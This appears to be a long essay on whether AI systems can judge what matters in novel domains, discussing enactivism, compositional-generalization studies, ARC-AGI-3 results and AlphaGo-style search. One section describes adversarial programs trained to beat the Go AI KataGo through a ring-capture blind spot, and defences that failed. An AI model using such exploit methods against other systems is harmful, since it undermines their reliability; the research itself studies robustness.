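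Similarly, if a community's standards determine which theorems are important, a system might learn those standards from the community's papers and referee reports, but it could not learn a standard that the community has yet to form. In that case, the mathematician's stakes give her a reason to keep asking which theorems matter, but not the answer. They may even mislead her, since she wants her ten years of work to have been worthwhile. Experiments are needed to determine whether having something to lose improves judgment on balance.

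Another difficulty is that a goal given by someone else can cover cases nobody foresaw. If the company had told its agent to look for better electrolytes and keep anything a scientist in any field might want to see, the film would have fallen under that instruction, though nobody had imagined it. Roli and Kauffman themselves mention "explore new areas" as a goal a designer might give a robot.

They also provide material for a reply, because designers choose much more than the goal. Someone who builds a floor-sweeping robot gives it a battery gauge, proximity sensors and a camera, but probably not a thermometer. If the power sockets are always under light bulbs, a robot that could develop a light sensor would find them faster, but a robot that can't detect light will never discover that light matters. A program can likewise have a wide range of targets and still be, as Jaeger and colleagues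 insist, inside a frame that someone else provided.

Missing sensors limit what a system can find out, but people have this limitation too. Nobody can feel a weak magnetic field, but people noticed that certain stones attracted iron, and eventually they built compasses. An agent in charge of a laboratory could likewise order a thermometer. The defenders have a stronger argument about the words "might want to see". The agent can apply its instruction to the film only if it can tell what a scientist would want, and here the scientists disagree. The broader the goal, the more the agent has to interpret, and if the goal is broad enough, interpreting it is the whole problem.

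### Froese's dilemma

Enactive theorists long held that competent language use requires the meaningful perspective of a living being, but language models now use language with considerable competence. Tom Froese, himself an enactivist, argues in *Sense-Making Reconsidered* that the school must therefore accept either that language models are sense-makers in their own right, despite having no living body, or that this kind of competence does not require sense-making. Thompson, Adam Frank and Marcelo Gleiser maintain in a chapter that no AI system comes close to realizing relevance. Froese replies that their position drew much of its force from past failures of AI, and that language models have in practice overcome the best known of these, the lack of common-sense knowledge.

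Froese concludes that language models are sense-makers of a new, non-biological kind, with a technological form of embodiment. He thinks the school would have to give up too much by denying this, because if a machine can be competent without sense-making, it is harder to insist that human thinking is bound up with lived experience. His position has changed markedly since *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, in which he, Durt and Fuchs traced the models' success to patterns in the way people use language.

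That earlier idea suggests a simpler solution, which is that a language model's competence may depend on sense-making that people have already done and written down. Similarly, a loudspeaker can sound like a violin only because people can play one. Competence would still depend on lived experience, though not the model's own. The school could then deny that language models are sense-makers without denying what they can do. The stakes view would also have a reason to predict that models will struggle where human precedent runs out, because nobody has done the sense-making there yet. Froese's own solution implies no such limit, but it leaves unclear what, if anything, his new kind of sense-maker has to lose.

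### What the view predicts

The stakes view doesn't predict how well a system with nothing at stake will handle a novel instance of a familiar problem, such as an untested compound of a familiar type. People have already worked out what matters in problems of that type, so neither success nor failure would count against the view.

This view's predictions for novel domains depend on how well defined the problem is. Jaeger expects programs to outdo people at problems that are hard but well defined, such as Go, complicated scheduling and very long proofs. A domain can be well defined even if no human has learned its regularities, as long as rules or a reliable score determine what counts as success. He expects programs to do worse than people where a problem is ill defined, where information is ambiguous or misleading, or where the task requires common sense, a change of perspective or a choice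 of goals. The electrolyte agent should therefore cope at very high pressure if the property that matters there is among those it already measures, but fail if it has to think of measuring something else.

The view's sharpest prediction is about cases that call for a new standard of importance. It predicts that the agent, faced with the film, will judge it by the standard it already has and call it contamination, without noticing that the standard itself is in doubt. A chemist might do the same, but the view implies that she could notice, because she can care about something her instructions never mentioned.

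Some predictions have already fared badly. Jaeger's 2023 list included common sense, which Froese now counts as a problem that language models have largely overcome, even though his school had reason to resist that conclusion. Roli and colleagues denied in 2022 that mathematical insight is algorithmic. They cited Andrew Wiles, who compared his work on Fermat's last theorem to stumbling around a series of dark rooms until he found the light switch in each. They argued that each switch is an insight that neither deduction nor induction can supply. An AI system has since solved an open Erdős problem without human help, but its argument closely followed earlier human ones, so people may already have supplied most of the insights.

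To make the view testable, its defenders would have to sort problems into well-defined and ill-defined ones before a machine attempts them. If they wait until the machine has succeeded, they can reply that the problem must have been well defined or that the machine only mimicked insight, and no result could count against the view. For the film, they would also have to say what good judgment would look like in the fourth week, while the chemist and the biologist are still arguing.

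## The view that new situations are made of familiar parts

A situation can be new even if every part of it is familiar. Nobody had seen the film in the ruined cell before, but materials scientists know how films grow, why brittle ones crack and how a defect in one layer of a crystal can repeat in the next. Biologists know what can follow when something copies itself along with its flaws. Perhaps an agent that has learned what matters about each of these things can work out what matters when they occur together, even if it has nothing at stake. If so, human precedent extends well beyond the cases people have recorded, to whatever an agent can assemble from them.

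### How judgments about parts carry over

Compositional generalization is the ability to solve an unfamiliar problem by combining familiar components. Someone who knows "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" can follow the instruction "jump twice" on first hearing it, because "twice" does the same thing to every action. Judgments of relevance can combine in a similar way. Suppose the electrolyte agent has read that a certain solvent gives off flammable vapour above 60 °C, and it measures a new cell heating to 70 °C. Nobody has put this solvent in this cell before, but the agent can still tell that the vapour matters and the solvent's colour doesn't.

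Neural networks used to be bad at combining familiar parts in new ways. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks on simple commands and found that a network that had seen "jump" only by itself usually failed at "jump twice". In 2023 they got much better results by training a network on a long series of tiny invented languages, so that it practised combining words it had just been given. In Skill-Mix, another early test, language models had to write a text that showed several named skills at once. Newer tests require reasoning, whose parts are harder to identify.

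Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist, distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combining joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when somebody first compared the heart to a pump. Exploring means finding something new within accepted rules, as a composer does when writing another fugue. Transforming changes the rules, which allows ideas that made no sense before. Mathematicians did this when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and developed new geometries. The familiar-parts view fits combining best, and it fits exploring as long as the rules hold. Transforming is harder to explain this way because it changes how the parts fit together.

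### Unusual pairings in science

Precedent would be a poor guide to important papers if they consisted mostly of unfamiliar material. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Uzzi and colleagues (2013) looked for familiar and unfamiliar combinations in the reference lists of 17.9 million papers. They counted how often papers cited works from each pair of journals together, then compared this with the count expected if the citations were shuffled at random. They expressed the comparison as a z score, which is the difference between the actual and expected counts divided by the standard deviation. In 1980 the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* had a z score of 21.55 with *Experientia*, a common partner, and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*, a rare one.

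A paper counted as conventional if its median z score was in the upper half of all papers, and as having some novelty if its 10th-percentile score was below zero. "Hits" were the 5 percent of papers with the most citations after eight years. Among papers from the 1990s, those that were conventional overall but had some novelty, meaning mostly familiar combinations with a few unusual ones, were hits most often, at 9.11 in 100. The rate was 5.82 for papers that were only conventional, 5.33 for those that only had novelty, and 2.05 for those with neither.

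This is encouraging for the familiar-parts view, but a journal is a crude stand-in for an idea, and citations measure influence, not quite the same thing as importance. A paper that transforms its field still has to cite something, so this method would record even that paper as a combination of earlier work. Conventional papers with an odd pairing were the most likely to be hits, but more than 90 percent of them were not.

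### Whether models can combine skills they learned separately

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) built mathematics tests inspired by Boden's three kinds. They trained a small model, with seven billion weights, by rewarding correct answers on a thousand problems at a time. The model often improved a great deal on harder versions of the practice problems. Its accuracy on one kind of logic puzzle rose by 53 percentage points.

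The model did worse at combining skills. In one example, it practises finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the roots of a polynomial. It is then tested on finding the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The first factorises into (x³ − 1)(x² + 1) and the second into (x² − 4)(x² + 1), so the answer is x² + 1. Anyone who sees that polynomials have factors just as numbers do can solve it. In almost every such test, the model got better at both skills separately but hardly any better at problems that needed them together.

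To test transformation, Sun and colleagues set problems on which the practised method becomes far too slow. For example, the model might learn to count words case by case, according to how often each letter appears. It is then asked to count the words of length n that can be made from n − 1 copies each of three letters. The quick way is to count all 3ⁿ strings and subtract the three that need n copies of one letter. Accuracy on such problems stayed near zero in most settings. But counting too many and subtracting the excess is an old method, so these problems require a change of method more than a transformation in Boden's sense.

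He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, varied how the parts fit together. They trained some models on single operations, such as inserting one number into a list, and others on whole sequences of operations. The simplest tasks repeated one operation many times, while others alternated between inserting and deleting. The hardest tasks split into branches whose results the model then had to combine. Practice on single operations helped a little with repetition, hardly at all with alternation, and least with branching, where accuracy fell to nearly zero although the model performed the single operations almost perfectly. Practice on whole sequences helped with both alternation and branching.

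He and colleagues give two reasons. Errors accumulate, so a model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time gets 30 steps in a row right only 55 percent of the time. A long sequence also produces intermediate states that practice on single steps never covers. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, likewise found that the shape of the combination matters. Their models had to combine a given set of numbers to reach a target. The models learned to reuse sub-calculations in new arrangements but had lasting trouble with some lopsided ones.

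Researchers disagree about whether a model can learn to combine skills merely by being rewarded for right answers. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, report that models acquire new skills this way, by composing old ones. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had every individual skill benefited from training on problems with three to five linked parts only if it had earlier seen worked examples with two parts. Practice on shorter combinations can also help models with longer ones. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on two-part problems raised a 30-billion-weight model's accuracy on three-part problems from 58 to 78 percent.

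Combining parts therefore looks like a separate skill, which a model learns mostly from examples of combination. The large commercial models have been trained on an enormous number of such examples, since every proof and every recipe is one. The failures of small models in these tests refute the simplest version of the view, in which knowing the parts is enough, but they don't show a limit on AI systems in general, since some of the AI proofs of 2026 combine methods that mathematicians already had.

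The software around a model can supply some of the missing skill. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies a harness, a program that decides what text a model sees and carries out the model's actions. In this harness, the main model writes a short program that cuts a long document into pieces, gives each piece to a fresh copy of the model and puts the answers together, so the main model never reads the whole document. Each copy gets a small, ordinary task, even when the whole task is unusual. After training only on short tasks, the system could handle tasks of the same kind that were 2 to 64 times longer. Training it to find texts in a similar style also helped it find analogous mathematics problems, because the same way of dividing the work suits both.

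When the new tasks had a different structure, the benefit was small. On eight such tests, the average score of the stronger of two models rose only from 46.1 to 48.5. Zhang and colleagues also took 87 tasks that their best model solved 97.5 percent of the time and set them in chains of four, with each answer unlocking the next task. If the tasks did not affect one another, the model should have finished at least about 90 percent of the chains (0.975⁴), since it had two tries at each task. It finished 55 percent, though part of the shortfall may come from choosing tasks on which the model had done well. After further training taught it to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself, it finished 77.5 percent. The four tasks were unrelated, so the growing record of earlier work presumably made the chain hard.

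### Games that do not state their aim

In most of these tests, the model knows what it is supposed to achieve, but in ARC-AGI-3, the current version of a well-known series of puzzle tests, it isn't told the goal. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the model gets a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a set of allowed actions at each step. It isn't told the rules either, so it has to try things, guess what counts as success and revise the guess. The score compares the number of actions it needs with the number that people need on their first attempt, and 100 percent means doing at least as well as people on every level.

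The best verified score was 0.51 percent when the test came out in March 2026, and 7.78 percent in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By early December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2 percent, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). These scores come from the standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it selects. With a harness that preserves earlier reasoning, GPT-6.2 Astra's score rose from 70.3 to 100 percent, and the score of Google's Gemini 4 Argon rose from 49.8 to 97.5 percent.

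A model that must choose its own notes has to judge, before it understands the game, which observations will be relevant later. Poor judgment of relevance might explain part of the gap between the harnesses, though a model also loses time if it has to reconstruct earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that no leading model solved more than the first level of one game under the official harness. An earlier OpenAI model solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense long histories.

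These results are awkward for the stakes view, since Jaeger expected programs to do worse than people where a task requires a choice of goals. He could reply that the designers chose the goal and the agent only has to find it. The results fit the familiar-parts view better. Each game is new, but its designers built it from basic ideas that people share, such as objects and counting, and human players can solve all of the games. GPT-6 Astra played by writing down the mechanics of each game as logical rules, in a shorthand it made up, and then planning with them. So models can now combine familiar ideas well enough to discover an unfamiliar goal, at least when someone has made sure there is one. ARC Prize is planning a successor for early 2027 that will require new ideas.

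### The number of possible combinations

The main objection to the view is that there are far too many combinations of familiar parts to try them all. Suppose the electrolyte agent knows 1,000 techniques, and some set of three would solve its problem. There are 166,167,000 possible sets of three, and a laboratory that tried 100 a day would need more than 4,500 years to test them all. Somebody has to choose which sets to try, and that choice is itself a judgment of relevance, so the view seems to assume the ability it was meant to explain.

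Defenders can reply that the agent can learn this judgment too. Researchers rely on a sense of which techniques suit which problems instead of going through all 166 million sets, and a system might acquire a similar sense from the record of what has worked. If it narrows the 1,000 techniques to the 20 most promising, only 1,140 sets of three remain, and the laboratory can try them all in 12 days.

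This shortcut works only if each of the three techniques looks promising by itself. If one is useless without the other two, the agent will discard it at the start. The agent could judge whole sets instead, but it would have to be extremely accurate. Suppose 100 of the 166 million sets would work, and the agent accepts 90 percent of the good sets and 1 percent of the bad ones. It will accept 90 good sets and about 1.66 million bad ones, or about one good set in every 18,000. That may be tolerable if a computer can check each set in a fraction of a second, as it can with some proofs, but not if each check takes a day in a laboratory.

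The reply fails when parts interact in ways that their earlier uses do not reveal. Bleach and ammonia are both good for cleaning a bathroom, but using them separately does not reveal that they give off a poisonous gas when mixed. A chemist can foresee the gas because she thinks of them as molecules and is familiar with that kind of reaction. A more detailed description of the parts may therefore make a surprising interaction predictable.

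Sometimes the finer level still works where ordinary experience doesn't. Every chemistry student learns why sodium and chlorine combine one to one in table salt. At very high pressure, they can also form a compound with three chlorine atoms for every sodium atom. Researchers couldn't have predicted this compound from the rules of thumb of ordinary chemistry, but they did predict it by calculating how the electrons would behave, and then made it. An electrolyte agent with the same equations and enough computing power could do the same in its second week. But such calculations soon require too much computing power as the number of atoms grows, and many fields have no equations to use. The agent then has to experiment, because it can't predict what the parts do together from what it has read about them.

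### Whether recombination can change what counts as a good result

The standard of success stayed fixed in the examples so far, but it changed in the nineteenth-century algebraic theory of invariants. An invariant is an expression that keeps its value when the variables change in certain ways. In the quadratic ax² + bx + c, for example, b² − 4ac stays the same if x shifts by a constant. In 1868 Paul Gordan proved that, for a large class of expressions in two variables, a finite list of invariants generates all the others, and his proof gave a way to construct the list. For the next twenty years, a good result in this field was usually an explicit list.

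In 1888 David Hilbert proved that a finite list exists for any number of variables, but his proof did not show how to find it. Gordan thought this was not a proper proof and reportedly called it theology, not mathematics. By the old standard, Hilbert had not completed the main task. Within a few decades, algebraists considered proofs of this kind normal and the long lists largely irrelevant.

Most of the parts Hilbert used were old. Mathematicians had argued by contradiction since antiquity, and in other fields they had already proved that things exist without producing them. One could call his change a combination, since he applied a standard from elsewhere to invariants, or say that he dropped the rule that an answer must include the list, which sounds more like Boden's transforming. The difference is smaller than it looks, because dropping a requirement to see what can be proved without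 it is itself a familiar move. A system that treats standards like any other parts, to be borrowed, joined or dropped, can propose a new standard.

But plenty of people could have proposed lower requirements, and most such proposals deserve to fail. The new approach won mathematicians over largely through its results. It settled all at once a question that had resisted twenty years of calculation, and its ideas proved useful far beyond invariants. In 1893 Hilbert also showed how to compute the lists in principle, which partly satisfied the old standard. Both sides already valued generality and usefulness, so the new standard had some precedent, and a system that had learned those values could have seen something in its favour. Those values did not determine how much generality would justify losing an explicit answer, and Gordan, who knew the field as well as anyone, at first weighed the two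 differently.

The electrolyte agent could get about as far with the film. Biologists ask whether a thing makes copies of itself, whether the copies vary, and whether the variations affect which copies last. The agent can ask the same about a pattern of defects, find that it at least copies itself, and report that "contamination" may be the wrong word. It needs no stakes to do this, though on the stakes view it wouldn't notice the problem. It would still have to decide how much a film that passes one of the three tests is worth compared with a better battery. It also has to decide whether to keep the cell, and can't wait some years first, as algebraists could to see what Hilbert's approach led to.

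## The view that a goal and feedback can replace human examples: Go and chess

Algebraists accepted Hilbert's way of working because of what it let them prove. Perhaps a machine can also learn what matters from results, as long as it has a goal and can quickly find out whether an action served it. On this view, human examples are only a shortcut. A system without any can try things, track the results and discover for itself which features of a situation deserve attention. It produces its own precedents and doesn't need stakes, because a supplied goal such as winning a game is enough.

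The best evidence comes from Go, in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The rules are short, but they don't show which of the two or three hundred legal moves are worth considering. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist found rules of thumb for this that worked well enough, so programs had to learn it for themselves.

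### From human games to the rules alone

DeepMind's program AlphaGo began with a sense of relevance borrowed from humans. Researchers first trained it to imitate 100,000 games by top amateurs, then had it play against itself and learn from the results (Quanta Magazine, 2017). In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, four games to one.

Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that it started with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. For comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours,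 so skill at predicting human moves is evidently different from skill at playing Go.

AlphaGo Zero learned much of what people know about Go, but in a different order. It rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred variations that nobody had known. Human beginners learn early about ladders, which are zigzag chases that can run across the board, but AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn them.

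In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with a program called AlphaZero. In chess, it played Stockfish, a champion program that judged positions by features people had designed. After nine hours of training, AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games and drew the rest, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined about 70 million. It could hardly have won while examining so many fewer positions unless it was good at choosing which ones to examine.

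People still contributed a good deal to AlphaZero. Its designers gave it the complete rules, which it used to simulate moves and score finished games, and they matched its network to the grid of the board. But they gave it no examples of good moves or advice about what makes a move good.

### How the search learns what to ignore

Before each move, these programs run hundreds or thousands of simulations. Each one follows a possible continuation of the game for a few moves and then estimates who is winning. At every position along the way, the search picks the move with the highest value of

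Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average estimate so far for continuations that start with this move, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. P, the prior, is the probability the network assigns to the move before any search. N is the number of times the search has tried any move from this position, n is the number of times it has tried this one, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Q favours moves that have done well. The rest of the formula favours promising moves that the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as n grows.

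P therefore works as a learned relevance filter. A low P keeps the search away from a move without further work, whereas Dennett's third robot spent its time dismissing irrelevant facts one by one. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) compares this filtering to how professional players calculate only the moves they know are worth the time.

A filter like this could easily hide a good but unusual move. To see how the search can still find one, take a position with only two moves and let c be 2. The usual move has a prior of 99 percent, and the search keeps estimating its value at 0.1. The odd move has a prior of 1 percent, and its Q starts at 0 because the search has not tried it yet. After 100 simulations, all of them spent on the usual move, the scores are

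- usual move: 0.1 + 2 × 0.99 × 10 / 101 ≈ 0.30
- odd move: 0 + 2 × 0.01 × 10 / 1 = 0.20

The usual move's score falls as the search visits it more, while the odd move's score rises with √N. After 163 simulations, the odd move's score is slightly higher, so the search tries it. If the estimate comes back as 0.5, the odd move's score jumps to 0.63, against 0.25 for the usual move, and the search keeps returning to it. If the estimates hold, the odd move will have about 1,400 visits after 1,600 simulations, the number AlphaGo Zero ran for each move in training.

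Training then changes the filter by moving the network's priors closer to each move's share of the visits, which for the odd move is now about 88 percent instead of 1. A single position changes the weights only slightly, but over many games the network comes to favour such moves before any search, even in positions new to it. The next search starts with a better filter and can find subtler moves. Training also adjusts the network's estimates to match who won, which stops the process from drifting away from the goal.

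The search can still miss a good move whose merit lies far ahead. If the first estimate for the odd move were −0.3, its score would drop to −0.17, and the search would not try it again within 1,600 simulations. During training, the developers add random noise to the priors so that the search tries unlikely moves more often, but this doesn't guarantee that it will look far enough ahead. Learned priors can even override look-ahead within a network, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) found for Leela, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero.

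### Move 37

In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's 37th move put a stone on the fifth line from the edge. Conventional wisdom held that such a move gave the opponent too much territory along the side, and professional commentators first took it for a mistake. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place to help AlphaGo win. Lee said he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but this move convinced him that "surely, AlphaGo is creative."

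Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the chance of anyone playing the move at 1 in 10,000. With a prior that low, the search in the two-move example would need about 270,000 simulations before it tried the odd move. That is a lot, but AlphaGo ran on many machines at once. Lee also played a move with a 1 in 10,000 chance in the fourth game, the only one he won.

Move 37 shows that search and feedback can override a borrowed sense of relevance. AlphaGo had started from human games, so the move doesn't show that a system can do without them. AlphaGo Zero is better evidence that search and feedback can replace a borrowed sense of relevance, at least in Go.

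### What people could learn from the programs

People could not learn much from AlphaZero if it were only calculating faster than they do. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's play for ideas that human chess lacked, and tried to teach them to four leading grandmasters, including the former world champions Vladimir Kramnik and Hou Yifan.

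They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger, disagreed about the best move. In each position they compared the line of play that the search preferred with inferior lines that it rejected. At every step of a line, the activity inside the network forms a long list of numbers, z. The researchers looked for another list, v, with as few important entries as possible, such that v · z was at least as high along the preferred line as along the rejected ones. Such a v stands for something that the preferred line has more of, perhaps space or active pieces. (They reversed the comparison for things AlphaZero was trying to avoid.)

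The researchers kept only the candidates that a weaker network could learn from examples, which ruled out 97.6 percent of them. They also dropped any candidate that patterns in human games could explain as well as patterns in AlphaZero's games could.

The grandmasters first solved puzzles based on the remaining ideas, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles. Their scores rose from 0 to 42 percent, from 33 to 58, from 25 to 42 and from 38 to 44. Each round had only 12 or 16 puzzles, and the last gain amounts to a single puzzle. The study had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, and the new puzzles may have been easier. Answers were also counted as correct only if they matched the move AlphaZero would have played. The results are encouraging, but they don't establish how much the grandmasters learned.

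One of the puzzles shows what AlphaZero had found. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and only then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's move slightly exposed Black's king. In one of the lines that could follow, White comes out ahead by giving up the queen, a sacrifice that most players would never consider and that loses if the pawn has not moved.

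Schut and colleagues suggest that human players learn general principles, such as getting the king to safety early, which influence what they treat as relevant. AlphaZero seems to give less weight to the value of the pieces and more to space and activity. If Schut and colleagues are right, human precedent can lead players to overlook what matters as well as help them notice it.

Evidence of this also comes from professional Go. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chances, compared with the alternatives. According to Kowatek's *AI’s Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing*, the quality of play had been fairly constant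 for 66 years and began to rise after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017. Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game. Scientific American reports that after these victories, new moves added more to quality on average than familiar ones, and that memorising the programs' moves could not fully explain the improvement.

The timing does not prove that AlphaGo was the cause. And because a program did the scoring, players who had picked up the programs' habits would score higher even if those habits didn't help against people. Still, professionals seem to have neglected good moves for decades because nobody played them. People now learn from machines what is worth considering, rather than the reverse.

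### A blind spot in a superhuman program

KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download, and it learned much as AlphaZero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, to find KataGo's weaknesses. The adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 97 percent of games against KataGo playing much better than any human, although the adversary is so bad at Go that amateurs beat it.

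The adversary encourages KataGo to surround a small group of stones. KataGo's own stones then form a ring, which the adversary slowly surrounds from outside. Once no empty points remain next to the ring, the adversary captures it and wins. KataGo has many chances to save the ring, but for most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent. Often that estimate falls sharply only one move before the capture.

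People can see this threat coming. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the adversary's games and then won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a professional beat virtually anyone.

KataGo failed to recognize what was relevant. The number of empty points left around the ring decided the game and was visible on the board, but the network gave it almost no weight. According to a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, the network may estimate a group's safety by passing counts of empty points from stone to stone, a shortcut that would work in more than 99.9 percent of cases. On a ring, the count can presumably go round more than once, making the group look safer than it is. Self-play rarely produces such rings, so little in training would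 have corrected the shortcut.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary then lost all 50 games in one test, but after more training it began to win again with a variation on the same trick. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later networks and also tested two other defences. For one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a different one. Newly trained adversaries beat all three defences. The table shows some of the results, each for the adversary that succeeded.

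| Version of KataGo | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| May 2023, some training on rings | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| December 2023, more training on rings | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
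| May 2024, still more training on rings | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |

More search helps, but even ten million simulations per move, which can take over an hour, don't solve the problem. Tseng and colleagues tested no network newer than the one from May 2024, so later ones may be harder to beat.

These results are a problem for the view that feedback can replace human examples. Feedback teaches a self-taught system only about situations that arise in its own play. Those situations are its precedents, and it can fail where they run out, even in positions that any amateur can handle. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that always faces an opponent like itself has little reason to explore. To a human, the variations of the trick differ only slightly and are about equally easy to answer, but KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular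 rings without learning the general idea.

It is less clear that the results support the stakes view. Training KataGo on ring positions was enough for it to defeat the original adversary, even though it still had nothing at stake. The comparison with people is also a little unfair, because nobody can play millions of games against an unchanging copy of a grandmaster to find a weakness. Human experts may have blind spots that no one has had the means to find.

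### What a board game leaves out

The success of Go and chess programs refutes the broad claim that a system with nothing at stake must fail without human precedent. Within days, AlphaGo Zero came to prefer some moves that people hadn't found in thousands of years of playing Go. Defenders of the stakes view can reply that this doesn't refute Jaeger, because a board game is a small world, where he expected programs to outdo people.

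The defenders' reply is more convincing on how hard feedback is to get. A game of Go takes a computer very little time and ends with a clear result, which is why AlphaGo Zero could play 4.9 million of them. At 100 cells a day, the electrolyte agent would need 134 years to run as many trials. Its results would also be less certain, since a cell can fail because of a bad seal. AlphaGo Zero could run 1,600 simulations before each move only because the rules specify exactly what every move does, and nobody has such rules for a new solvent at very high pressure. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learned to predict the consequences of its moves instead of using the rules in its search, but it still had to learn from the results of a great many games.

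Go and chess therefore test judgment in a novel domain, like the one the electrolyte agent entered in its second week. They suggest that the agent could learn what matters there if it could run enough experiments. The film in the fourth week is different, because no experiment can show whether it is important. Go and chess have no equivalent problem, because the definition of winning never changes. The grandmasters called some of AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "very nice", but its training gave every win the same reward, regardless of how it was achieved.

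### Self-play beyond games

Researchers have since looked for other fields where results can be checked easily and with certainty. Formal mathematics is the closest to a game, because a computer can check every step of a proof. DeepMind's AlphaProof combined language models with AlphaZero's methods of learning and search. Together with a geometry program, it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Another DeepMind system, AlphaEvolve, searches for better computer programs and found a new way to multiply matrices. Hassabis presents both as successors to AlphaGo. They resemble the original AlphaGo more than AlphaGo Zero, because they start with language models trained on human text and use feedback to improve on what those models learned.

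A Go program gets its practice from its opponent, but a system that is learning to reason needs a supply of problems. In several recent projects, one model therefore sets problems for another to solve. *SPADE* (2026) reviews this work and mentions that one such system, R-Zero, stopped improving after a while. Another, PasoDoble, kept improving for longer by basing its problems on knowledge from the text used to train language models. So in this case, at least, human material helped extend the gains from self-play.

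Verdicts are harder to obtain outside games and proofs. Some systems judge their own answers, and *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) is about self-play without a separate checker. The same misunderstanding can then produce both a wrong answer and a favourable verdict on it. AlphaGo Zero could also misjudge a position, but the score at the end of the game would correct it.

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) went furthest in doing without human examples. Their system has a generator, which searches among all possible computer programs for ones that produce useful sequences of symbols, and a learner, which tries to predict those sequences. The generator is rewarded for sequences at the edge of what the learner can predict, which is close to a reward for curiosity. Neither part trains on data from the real world, yet the more computing power the researchers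 spent on self-play, the better the learner predicted several kinds of natural data, and the improvement followed a regular curve. Apparently, some of the patterns that help with real data are so general that a system can learn them without human examples. Cowsik and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and predicting data still falls far short of judging which patterns in it are important.

Hassabis has proposed a harder test for machines, which is to invent a game as deep, elegant and worthy of study as Go. Computers can already produce new games, and *GameSmith* (2026) uses synthesised ones for self-play. But a game can be good practice for a program without being one that people would want to study for a lifetime, and the program can't judge from the score whether the game was worth inventing.

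## The view that people decide what matters, and where the four views part

If people decide what matters, a machine can't discover it for them. On this view, a game becomes worth a lifetime of study because people choose to spend their lives on it, and the same is true of theorems and scientific discoveries. A program that tried to invent a game as worthy of study as Go might fail for lack of skill, but it might also fail because a game has no such worth for a program to detect.

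Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, defends this view for mathematics. All theorems are equally true, and most have no direct practical use, so Braverman concludes that they get their significance from the value people give them. Mathematicians could ignore this while they judged results by difficulty. A result counted if it brought a well-known goal closer or overcame a famous obstacle. AI systems can now prove hard theorems on demand, so mathematicians have to decide openly which questions deserve attention.

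### Moving the goalposts

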